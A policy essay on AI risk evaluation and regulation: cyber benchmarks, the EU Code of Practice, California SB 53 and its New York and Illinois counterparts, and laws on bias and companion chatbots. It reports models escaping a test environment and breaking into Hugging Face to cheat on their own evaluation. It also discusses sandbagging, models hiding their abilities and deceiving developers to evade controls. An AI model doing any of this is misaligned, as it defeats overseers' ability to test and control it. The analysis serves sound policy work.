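Mougan and colleagues conclude that each benchmark offers something the others cannot provide at a lower burden, so all three have a place on the frontier. However, they overstate what CyberGym measures when they say it realistically tests discovery and exploitation from end to end. Wang and colleagues describe reproducing known flaws as their main task and leave exploitation to future work. Their harder version omits the description of the flaw, but the agent still only has to cause a crash. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a successor by some of the same researchers, says that existing evaluations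 miss the full process from discovery to repair. A regulator worried about working attacks might therefore learn more from BountyBench, although it is much smaller.

CyberGym's main advantage is precision. If a model solves half the tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 26 percentage points with 14 tasks, 15 with 40 and 2.5 with CyberGym's 1,507, assuming the tasks are independent. Wang and colleagues also provide a random subset of 300 tasks, which should cost around $600 and has a margin of about 6 points, which would be precise enough for many decisions.

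Even $3,000 is trivial for a company that trains frontier models, though newer models that reason for longer may cost more to test. The larger burdens are engineers' time, access for outsiders and delays to release. Adding one task to BountyBench can take tens of hours of manual work. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the EU's Code of Practice, evaluation teams need enough time to do the work competently, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

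### Starting with a cheap test

Mougan and colleagues suggest increasing the burden in steps:

1. The provider runs a cheap test, such as HonestCyberEval.
2. If the model clearly fails, testing can stop. A model that cannot find a flaw in the files it has been given is unlikely to find one in a large program.
3. If the result is unclear or worrying, or the model scores near the maximum, the provider moves on to BountyBench or CyberGym. It continues until evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

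A cheap first test saves money even if it rarely makes further testing unnecessary. In the invented example, running test B before test E costs an extra €5,000 but saves €250,000 whenever B clears the model, so it saves money on average if B clears more than 2% of models. A bigger danger than wasting the €5,000 is that B clears a model by mistake.

A model can fail a test that it has the ability to pass. Ristea and Mavroudis found that OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes refused tasks that it later solved. In BountyBench, two agents refused 11% and 14% of the time, and in CyberGym, OpenAI's o4-mini often stopped early to ask the user for confirmation. To address this, the Code requires evaluators to draw out a model's full abilities with at least as much skill as the attackers in the scenario would have, and to guard against models that deliberately underperform.

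But these requirements apply only to the full assessment before release and its later repeats. The Code also requires "lighter-touch" tests throughout a model's life, which do not have to meet the same standards and can therefore lack the safeguards that make a failure believable. For the full assessment, the Code usually expects state-of-the-art methods and accepts less advanced ones only if they can "conclusively" rule out the risk.

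Cheap tests also become outdated. The 2024 model o1-preview solved 13 of HonestCyberEval's 14 tasks. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. An evaluator would learn almost nothing from running HonestCyberEval on models that capable, and should start with a harder test.

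### How many scenarios cover a risk

Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that the three benchmarks do not cover the whole risk of cyber misuse, and give cryptanalysis (code-breaking) as an example of what is missing. CyberGym is narrower still, since it deals mainly with memory errors in C and C++ programs. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists benchmarks for other ways an attack can succeed: tricking people, reconnaissance, moving from one compromised machine to another, and cooperation between agents.

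The July incident also falls outside the article's scenario, because no malicious actor directed the attack. Stan reports that the models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. Testing their ability to find flaws might have shown that they had the necessary skill, but not that they would use it to cheat.

A single scenario can be enough to show that a risk is unacceptable, but showing that the risk is acceptable requires evidence about all the important scenarios. Suppose an attacker could use a model in four independent ways, each with an expected harm of €10 million a year. If a perfect test rules out one of them, the total expected harm falls from €40 million to €30 million a year, but the regulator learns nothing from the test about the other three.

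Scope also affects which tests are worth running. In the invented example, test D measured flaw-finding poorly, but it was the only test that involved deceiving staff. If the regulator adds that scenario, C no longer dominates D, because C provides no information about deception. Widening the scope may therefore make a test necessary even though its price and results haven't changed.

The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios, defined as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, but does not say how many are enough. A small set is easier to defend if every route to the harm depends on a step that the tests cover. For instance, if every attack needed a new software flaw, a model's inability to find one would rule out all of them. In practice, an attacker can instead persuade an employee to reveal a password. Where the routes share no step, a provider could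 reasonably stop testing once the untested scenarios would not change its decision even on pessimistic assumptions, though this leaves out scenarios that nobody has thought of.

### Bias and emotional dependence

Quick screening works for hacking because some tasks are clearly harder than others, and a model that fails the easy ones will probably fail the rest. For bias, a good result on one test is weak evidence about other kinds of bias, because a model might treat applicants with different names equally but mark down those who write in a dialect. A bad result is much more informative because the test has found the harm itself. Evaluators could therefore stop testing for bias early after a bad result but not after a good one, which is the opposite of the rule for hacking.

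Testing for one particular bias can be cheap and realistic, but detecting small differences requires large samples. With separate groups and an acceptance rate of about 50%, an evaluator would need roughly 39,000 applications per group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. Pairing applications that are identical except for dialect reduces that number. A one-point gap means 10,000 extra rejections for every million applicants. Most of the burden comes from repeating the test for many groups, languages and uses.

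Emotional dependence on a chatbot is harder to screen for because it develops over time and depends on the person. A short test can show whether a model flatters users or discourages them from ending a conversation, but not whether they will come to rely on it in a harmful way. Simulated users cannot become dependent, so better evidence would come from studies of real users. But long studies delay release, and monitoring after release detects harm only once it has begun.

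The Code provides for both kinds of evidence. Its suggested methods include interviews with vulnerable people, user feedback and support for outside research. These steps become part of a full risk analysis only if the provider decides that the risk is systemic. Mougan and colleagues let a model's number of potential users influence how much testing it needs, so their method could justify demanding studies of a popular chatbot, though they do not work through such a case.

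### Open-ended testing

The Code also requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour and for the limits of what a model can do. This partly makes up for an incomplete list of scenarios. Wang and colleagues did a version of this by giving agents the code of 431 projects without saying what was wrong with it. OpenAI's GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, which led the researchers to 22 previously unknown flaws.

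That search specified the kind of harm but left open where the flaws might be. A broader exercise might have people from many backgrounds use a chatbot for several weeks and report anything that worried them. If they discovered a new route to harm, the provider could add it to its scenarios and design a test for it. The discovery could also stop the provider from avoiding outside evaluation on the grounds that the model is "similarly safe" to an older one.

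The frontier is less helpful for choosing open-ended tests, because nobody can say in advance how much they will reveal, and finding nothing is weak evidence of safety. A provider that looked only at expected information per euro might cut these tests first. The Code requires some open-ended testing in every full evaluation but does not specify how much.

### The Joint Research Centre's proposal

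Mougan and colleagues discuss how thoroughly to test models already subject to the strictest rules. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, discusses which models those rules should cover. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published this study by an outside expert, but the study does not represent the Commission's position.

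Vanschoren proposes two triggers. One is a high level of general capability, and the other is a harmful tendency revealed by safety benchmarks. The second is meant to identify models that are not among the most advanced but are still dangerous, for example because they readily help with cyberattacks. To limit the cost, the study recommends two stages:

1. All general-purpose models take inexpensive capability tests, along with efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control.
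2. Models above a capability threshold, and those used in high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis, take more demanding safety tests. The same should presumably apply to models that raised an alarm in the first stage.

The first stage partly defeats the purpose of the second trigger. A less capable model with a severe bias could fall below the threshold and raise no concern about manipulation or loss of control. It would then never be tested for bias unless someone intended to use it in a high-risk field. The proposal is better at finding less capable models that are manipulative, because it tests every model for manipulation at the start.

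Vanschoren also acknowledges that safety benchmarks are immature. The study describes benchmarks for cybersecurity as fairly well developed, but those for manipulation and loss of control as at an early stage. It cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, many of them narrow. It also notes that the Code emphasizes misuse more and bias less than most safety research does. It recommends that an expert group update the benchmarks regularly, possibly every six months.

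### Access and judgement

Disputes over the burden of testing are likely to be sharper when evaluators need access to a company's internal systems. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the provider's information is insufficient to check compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission request, among other things, source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the same access the provider's employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' work.

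The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so it also depends on the scenario. Ordinary access through a programming interface may be enough to test whether a model will write attack code. Evaluators who suspect a model is hiding its abilities may need to see its internal reasoning or training records.

The AI Office is considering "embedded" evaluations, in which outside experts work with a provider's systems, staff and documents for an extended period. In its *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, the European Commission invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on these evaluations. The workshop may cover which systemic risks they suit best. Outside experts could also ease a staff shortage, since the unit responsible for enforcement has 36 people, according to Stan.

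Under the method of Mougan and colleagues, officials must still judge how informative a test has to be, when two tests are similar enough to count as equally effective, and how much burden extra information justifies. Mougan and colleagues call for research on these questions but expect the final balance to remain a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". They lean towards caution, giving considerable weight to further testing until evaluators have adequate confidence in their estimates, though what counts as adequate is also a matter of judgement.

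They also recommend choosing scenarios that represent a wider range of risks, but offer no method for checking whether a scenario does so.

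## State laws that define catastrophe by deaths and dollars

California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk with numerical thresholds, which the EU's definition of systemic risk lacks. The risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, and this requirement excludes more than the thresholds do.

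### The bill that California's governor vetoed

California's first attempt was the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, which both houses of the state legislature passed in late August. It covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for operations. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties, with no number specified, or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

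SB 1047 would have placed heavy duties on developers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, before training a model a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, also lists annual audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. If a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

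Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly to its scope. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used to make critical decisions or handle sensitive data.

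The objection about use applies better to everyday harms, such as biased lending, than to the dangers SB 1047 addressed. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even if nearly all its customers use it to write emails.

Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He appointed a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. According to the committee's analysis, the experts advised lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines.

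### What counts as catastrophic in SB 53

Newsom signed the next bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above either threshold. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

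- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that people could find in a substantially similar form without an AI model. This follows the experts' advice about marginal risk, since a model that repeats a public web page adds little danger. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage, so a developer whose mistake reduced the stock market's value by $5 billion would not reach the threshold on that basis.

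The legislature changed the definition considerably before passing the bill. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), describes the July 2025 draft.

| Element | Draft of July 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Harm that can be added together | From one incident, scheme or course of conduct | From one incident |
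| Cyberattacks | The model carries out an attack or assists with one | The model attacks with no meaningful human oversight |
| Reportable access to model weights | Any unauthorised access | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Reportable loss of control | Causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Causes death or bodily injury |
| Reportable deception to get around the developer's controls | Any, outside a test designed to provoke it | Only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

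Halving the casualty threshold widened the law, but the other changes in the table narrowed it. The lower threshold probably makes little difference to developers, because the same tests would reveal that a model can help someone build a chemical weapon, whether the weapon might cause 60 casualties or 600.

The change to the cyberattack provision removed a class of events from the definition. Suppose a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network. The July draft covered such an attack because the model assisted. Under the final text, the criminal's direction probably counts as human oversight, so the attack would fall outside the definition no matter how many patients died.

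The committee says amendments narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

### From the definition to the duties

The law's main duties refer back to catastrophic risk. They apply to "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10^26 operations, and most heavily to "large" ones, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million including affiliates:

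- A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk and how it protects the model's weights. It must then follow that framework.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as its intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments.
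- A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.
- Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

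SB 53 requires a company to explain how it chooses its limits but does not specify a level of risk at which the company must stop. A company with a lax framework complies as long as it publishes the framework, follows it and describes it honestly. SB 1047, by contrast, would have prohibited the release of an unreasonably dangerous model.

The law is therefore most useful against companies that make strong promises and later break them. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that the bill would formalise practices that many frontier developers already followed. It argued that without the bill, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety programmes. On this view, the law adds little burden, and its benefit depends on how likely companies would be to abandon their promises without it. A company can still weaken its framework, but it has to publish the change and a justification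 within 30 days.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called it excessive for paperwork errors and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. Only large developers face these fines. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they face no fine under this part of the law if they fail to.

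Newsom's objection about smaller models still applies to SB 53, which kept the compute threshold and added one for revenue. The trade groups repeated the objection, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as evidence that small developers can build influential and potentially risky models. They also quoted the governor's experts, who had cautioned against thresholds based on company size. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that another law might then be necessary.

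The two bills differ mainly in how much they burden developers. Publishing and reporting are far less burdensome than audits, shutdown systems and a possible ban on release, so legislators could justify requiring them with weaker evidence of danger. But a lighter law does not make a small, dangerous model safer.

The definition also affects which employees SB 53 protects as whistleblowers. Its new protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who works only on a chatbot's effects on users' mental health would normally have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

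### Three invented events

The following events are invented, and each involves a frontier model.

| Event | Catastrophic risk? | Reportable incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A chemical attack, planned with the model's expert-level help, seriously injures 60 people | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals use the model in 10,000 separate frauds that cost victims $2 billion in total | No | No |
| One user dies after months of conversations with a chatbot | No | Normally no |

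The chemical attack exceeds the threshold of 50 people and involves a listed weapon. It counts as a catastrophic risk if it was foreseeable and the attackers could not have found similar instructions without AI. The developer must then report it, because harm from a catastrophic risk is one of the four types of critical safety incident.

Small changes to the facts would reverse this result. If 15 of the 60 people had only minor injuries, 45 serious injuries would remain, which is too few. If the attackers had used an ordinary bomb, the developer would have nothing to report under SB 53, even if the bomb had injured 600 people. The model would not have helped with a listed weapon, acted without human oversight, or evaded anyone's control.

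The frauds cost twice the $1 billion financial threshold in total, but only $200,000 each on average. Theft by false pretences is on the list when a model acts without meaningful oversight, but no single fraud comes near the threshold. The frauds are not reportable under any other heading either, because nobody was hurt. Under the July draft, a prosecutor could have added the losses together if one group had run the frauds as a single scheme, but not if 10,000 unrelated criminals had committed them.

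The law does not define "single incident", which leaves some room for argument. If one AI agent emptied 10,000 accounts in an afternoon without human oversight, a court might treat the thefts as one incident. It would be much harder to argue that frauds committed by different people over a year were a single incident.

One death is far below 50, so the chatbot case does not involve a catastrophic risk. It could still be a reportable incident if the death resulted from "loss of control" of the model, another term the law leaves undefined. A chatbot that gives a vulnerable person terrible advice is usually still under its developer's control, since the developer can change it or switch it off. A lawyer might argue that a model that violates its developer's safety rules is out of control, but then almost any malfunction would qualify. The case would be clearer if an AI agent had bypassed its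 developer's restrictions and disabled a patient's medical device.

A single death can therefore be reportable when a $2 billion loss is not. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a model that could help build weapons, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until it caused a death or injury. The committee writes that reporting should help the state deal with potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", which is difficult when three of the four types of incident require harm to have already occurred.

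As an exception, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if nobody is hurt, when the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour are exempt. If an incident like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured no one, it would probably be reportable only as deception. The developer could argue that the behaviour happened during a test, but a test of hacking skill is not necessarily designed to make a model deceive its developer.

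### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December set the threshold at 100 people or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul had already agreed changes with the legislature. She said in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

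The amended text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the list of incidents and the exclusions. So does Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. All three states' laws would classify the three invented events the same way.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
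|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Casualty threshold | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property threshold | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

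The deadlines also start at different points. California allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses the reasonable-belief test. A company therefore cannot wait for an internal investigation to finish before reporting, although all three states let it correct the report later. In practice, a company operating in all three will have to meet the 72-hour deadline for most incidents.

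New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement disclosing their ownership and contacts, and to pay a fee or part of the system's cost. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its audit and framework publication requirements both start in 2028, so auditors will have a framework to check from the beginning.

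The Illinois auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents and publish the report with redactions. But the audit covers compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, not whether the model is safe, so an auditor could find that a company fully followed a weak framework. The incident-reporting rules, which are in a different section of the Act, are outside the audit's stated subject.

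A New York bill introduced in May 2026 would go further by having a state office set minimum standards for frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk" (LegiList, *S 10456*, 2026). That would bring back some of the substance of SB 1047 without changing which harms count.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a common regulatory model. This reduces the burden on developers, who can use much the same documents in each state, but any gap in California's definition of catastrophic risk also appears in the other two laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 2027, but its remit does not include the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's office may recommend changes to any part of the law in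 its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

### Harm that builds up

The main objection to the single-incident rule is that it ignores cumulative harm. Together, the 10,000 frauds cost more than a $1.5 billion cyberattack that would meet the definition, and the developer may be better placed than any police force to notice that the cases are connected.

The objection is particularly strong for fraud. The committee justified the listed incidents by saying that each involved a capability that once required expert knowledge. That is plausible for biological weapons, but people have always been able to commit fraud without expertise. AI instead increases the volume of fraud, because a model can deceive thousands of people at once for very little money. The single-incident rule excludes most of that extra harm, even though the law was meant to focus on marginal risk.

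Supporters of a narrow law can reply that it is easier to enforce. After an explosion or a cyberattack, officials can count the casualties and estimate the damage. To add up separate frauds, they would have to decide which cases belong together, over what period, and how much the model contributed to each. A developer might not know it had crossed the threshold until long after the reporting deadline.

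The reply has some merit, but the numerical thresholds make the current definition look more precise than it is. Officials still have to decide whether a risk was foreseeable, whether help was "expert-level", whether human oversight was "meaningful" and whether the model "materially" contributed. A developer can dispute any of these points even when everyone agrees on the number of casualties. The duties to publish a framework and a transparency report are much easier to enforce, and would remain so under a wider definition of catastrophe.

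Supporters can also point to laws that cover other harms. SB 53 states that its duties add to those under existing law and do not limit existing rights or remedies. Fraud is already a crime, and Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception. Companion-chatbot laws address some dangers to individual users. It would make little sense to require a catastrophic risk framework from every company with a biased hiring tool.

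But a law against fraud mainly punishes the fraudster. It does not normally require an AI developer to tell the state that criminals have used its model in thousands of cases. Whether other laws "cover the rest" therefore depends on the measure. They may punish offenders or compensate victims without giving the early warning that an incident report would.

One law can cover both kinds of harm without using the same threshold for both. Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a bill introduced in Illinois, proposed published safety plans and incident reports for large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers. A similar approach to fraud might keep the single-incident rule for frameworks but require a separate report when a developer learns that its model has contributed to many similar crimes. If the duty covered only what the developer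 already knew, it would add little burden but reward companies that avoided looking for such patterns. A duty to search for them would reveal more but require closer monitoring of customers' private conversations.

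## Laws aimed at everyday harms

Supporters of the state catastrophe laws argue that other statutes can deal with bias and harmful chatbots. Colorado has a law on automated decisions about jobs, loans and housing, California has one on companion chatbots, and the EU regulates sensitive uses of AI and bans a few others. The duties under these rules depend on what someone does with the AI, not on training compute or a minimum number of casualties.

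| Law | Assumed scenario | Main regulated party | Trigger | Measure | Remedy for the person harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | An automated tool leads an employer, lender or landlord to reject someone unfairly | The organisation using the tool | The tool materially influences a decision in one of seven fields | Notice beforehand, explanation after a bad result | Correction of wrong data and human review; damages only under other laws |
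| California SB 243 | A chatbot draws a vulnerable user, often a child, towards self-harm | The company offering the chatbot | Offering a companion chatbot in California | Disclosure, a suicide protocol, protections for minors | A lawsuit for at least $1,000 per violation |
| EU high-risk rules | AI in a sensitive field endangers someone's safety or rights | The system's provider, then its deployer | The intended use is on the Act's list | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | A complaint to a regulator and, for some decisions, an explanation |
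| EU nudification ban | Someone makes a sexual image of a real person without consent | Chiefly the provider | The system generates such content | Prohibition | A complaint to a regulator; damages only under other laws |

### Colorado replaces its law before it takes effect

Colorado's first law, SB 24-205, dates from May 2024 and was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated tool treats people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care and carry out annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) recounts that Governor Jared Polis signed the law but warned of a "complex compliance regime".

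The law was due to start in February 2026, but the state postponed it to 30 June, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. The federal Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups. In late April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)). On 14 May Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the 2024 law before it took effect and replaced it with one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

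The sponsors of the new law had much the same scenario in mind. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, one sponsor describes people who lose a job, a home or health care because of automated technology and cannot find out why. Legislators mainly changed the measures, dropping the duty of care and the impact assessments and relying on notices and individual rights instead.

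The text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. A tool "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The deployer must then do the following:

- Before using the tool, it tells people about it, for which a prominent public notice is enough.
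- Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it explains the decision and the tool's role in plain language.
- On request, it tells the person how to correct inaccurate data and offers a review by a trained human who can overturn the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. Until 2030, companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible. The law creates no new right to sue, but a rejected applicant can still bring a claim under existing discrimination law, and the court must divide the fault between the tool's developer and its deployer.

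The new measures work much better for some errors than for others. Suppose a retailer's program ranks 5,000 job applicants and marks down those who write in a particular dialect. A rejected applicant learns that the program ranked her and can correct a wrong employment date. But the law does not require the retailer to correct a score. Its explanation also need not cover how the program ranked other applicants, so she has no way of knowing that her dialect mattered. An annual assessment might have revealed the pattern, because the retailer has all 5,000 results.

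The attorney general could look for such patterns in the records that deployers must keep for three years. However, the legislature gave the department only $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

### Companion chatbots in California

Several deaths preceded California's chatbot law. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A 13-year-old girl died by suicide after reportedly having sexualised conversations with a role-playing chatbot (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to Lecher (2026), the California teenager Adam Raine died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August.

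Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law applies to chatbots that give humanlike responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" (quoted in Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd, *SB 243*). It exempts bots used only for tasks such as customer service.

The operator must tell users that the chatbot is AI if they could mistake it for a human. It must also have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must issue reminders every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

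The California Legislature's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) lets anyone injured by a violation sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Victims do not have to wait for an official to act, and the minimum makes it practical to sue over a small loss. Colorado's law provides neither a right for victims to sue nor minimum damages.

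An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed, would also have required outside audits. The final law relies on annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. SiliconANGLE reports that the trade group TechNet opposed the bill, saying it would stifle innovation, while child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media objected to "industry-friendly exemptions".

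It is not entirely clear whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which Raine was using. A California Legislature analysis of the bill contrasts ChatGPT and other general-use models with Replika and Character.ai, whose makers market them as companions. But the law's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and many people can form an attachment to a general-purpose assistant. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns of continuing uncertainty about such products.

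In September 2026, Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, which is named after Raine. Lecher reports that it will limit minors' time with chatbots and require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could be liable. OpenAI supported the law. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*, California's new requirements for companion chatbots open to children also include documented risk assessments, age checks and default settings that only a parent can change. Legislators thus moved from requiring companies to respond in a crisis to requiring them to look for dangers in advance.

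### The EU's high-risk uses and its newest ban

The EU rules for high-risk systems cover many of the same decisions as Colorado's law. The European Commission's overview of the legislation, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring, exam marking and software that sorts job applications. It also lists surgical robots and AI safety components in critical infrastructure. These uses can seriously endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

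Unlike Colorado, the EU puts the heaviest duties on the system's provider. Before selling a recruitment tool, for example, the provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its data and prepare technical documentation. The employer must follow the instructions and assign someone to oversee the tool. A job applicant would benefit from this work without having to suspect anything or file a complaint.

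None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but until then the people these systems assess must rely on older discrimination and data-protection law.

The same package banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate content without the consent of the person shown. The Commission's example is "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. It is the ninth on the Act's list of prohibited practices, which carry a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

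A ban on apps designed to undress people in photographs without their consent is easier to justify as proportionate than a ban on recruitment software. These apps have almost no legitimate benefit, and a warning label would not protect the person in the photograph, who never uses the app. Recruitment software can save time and may reduce bias, so banning it would sacrifice real benefits.

The ban also shows that a harm left to other laws can go without a specific rule for a while. In 2025, civil-society groups complained that the Code of Practice neglected intimate images made without consent. The ban on systems that make such images started about 17 months after the final Code came out.

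### Why these laws regulate uses

The same language model can rank job applicants, comfort a lonely teenager or summarise a meeting. When an employer uses it for hiring, only the employer can reconsider a rejection. A law meant to protect job applicants therefore tends to regulate the employer, whereas a law meant to prevent an attack with a pathogen made with AI's help regulates the developer, because the attacker will not comply with a notice requirement.

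SB 243 partly combines the two approaches. It regulates a type of product, companion chatbots, and a company that operates one may also have trained the model behind it. But the law's duties depend on offering the chatbot to users, so a company that only trains a model has none.

Colorado's law does not count a conversational system as decision-making technology if its terms of use prohibit using it for consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends it for that purpose. If a recruiter nevertheless pastes applications into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking, the recruiter's intention probably brings the chatbot under the law. The employer must then notify applicants, but the chatbot's developer is generally not liable for a use it neither intended nor advertised.

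These laws can also rely on victims' complaints and records of past decisions. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues more generally that AI safety law should be based on observable failures. Legislators can then write rules without deciding whether superintelligence is likely. For example, people who disagree about the risk of extinction can still agree that autonomous vehicles should obey speed limits. Companies can also follow measurable standards instead of making speculative promises.

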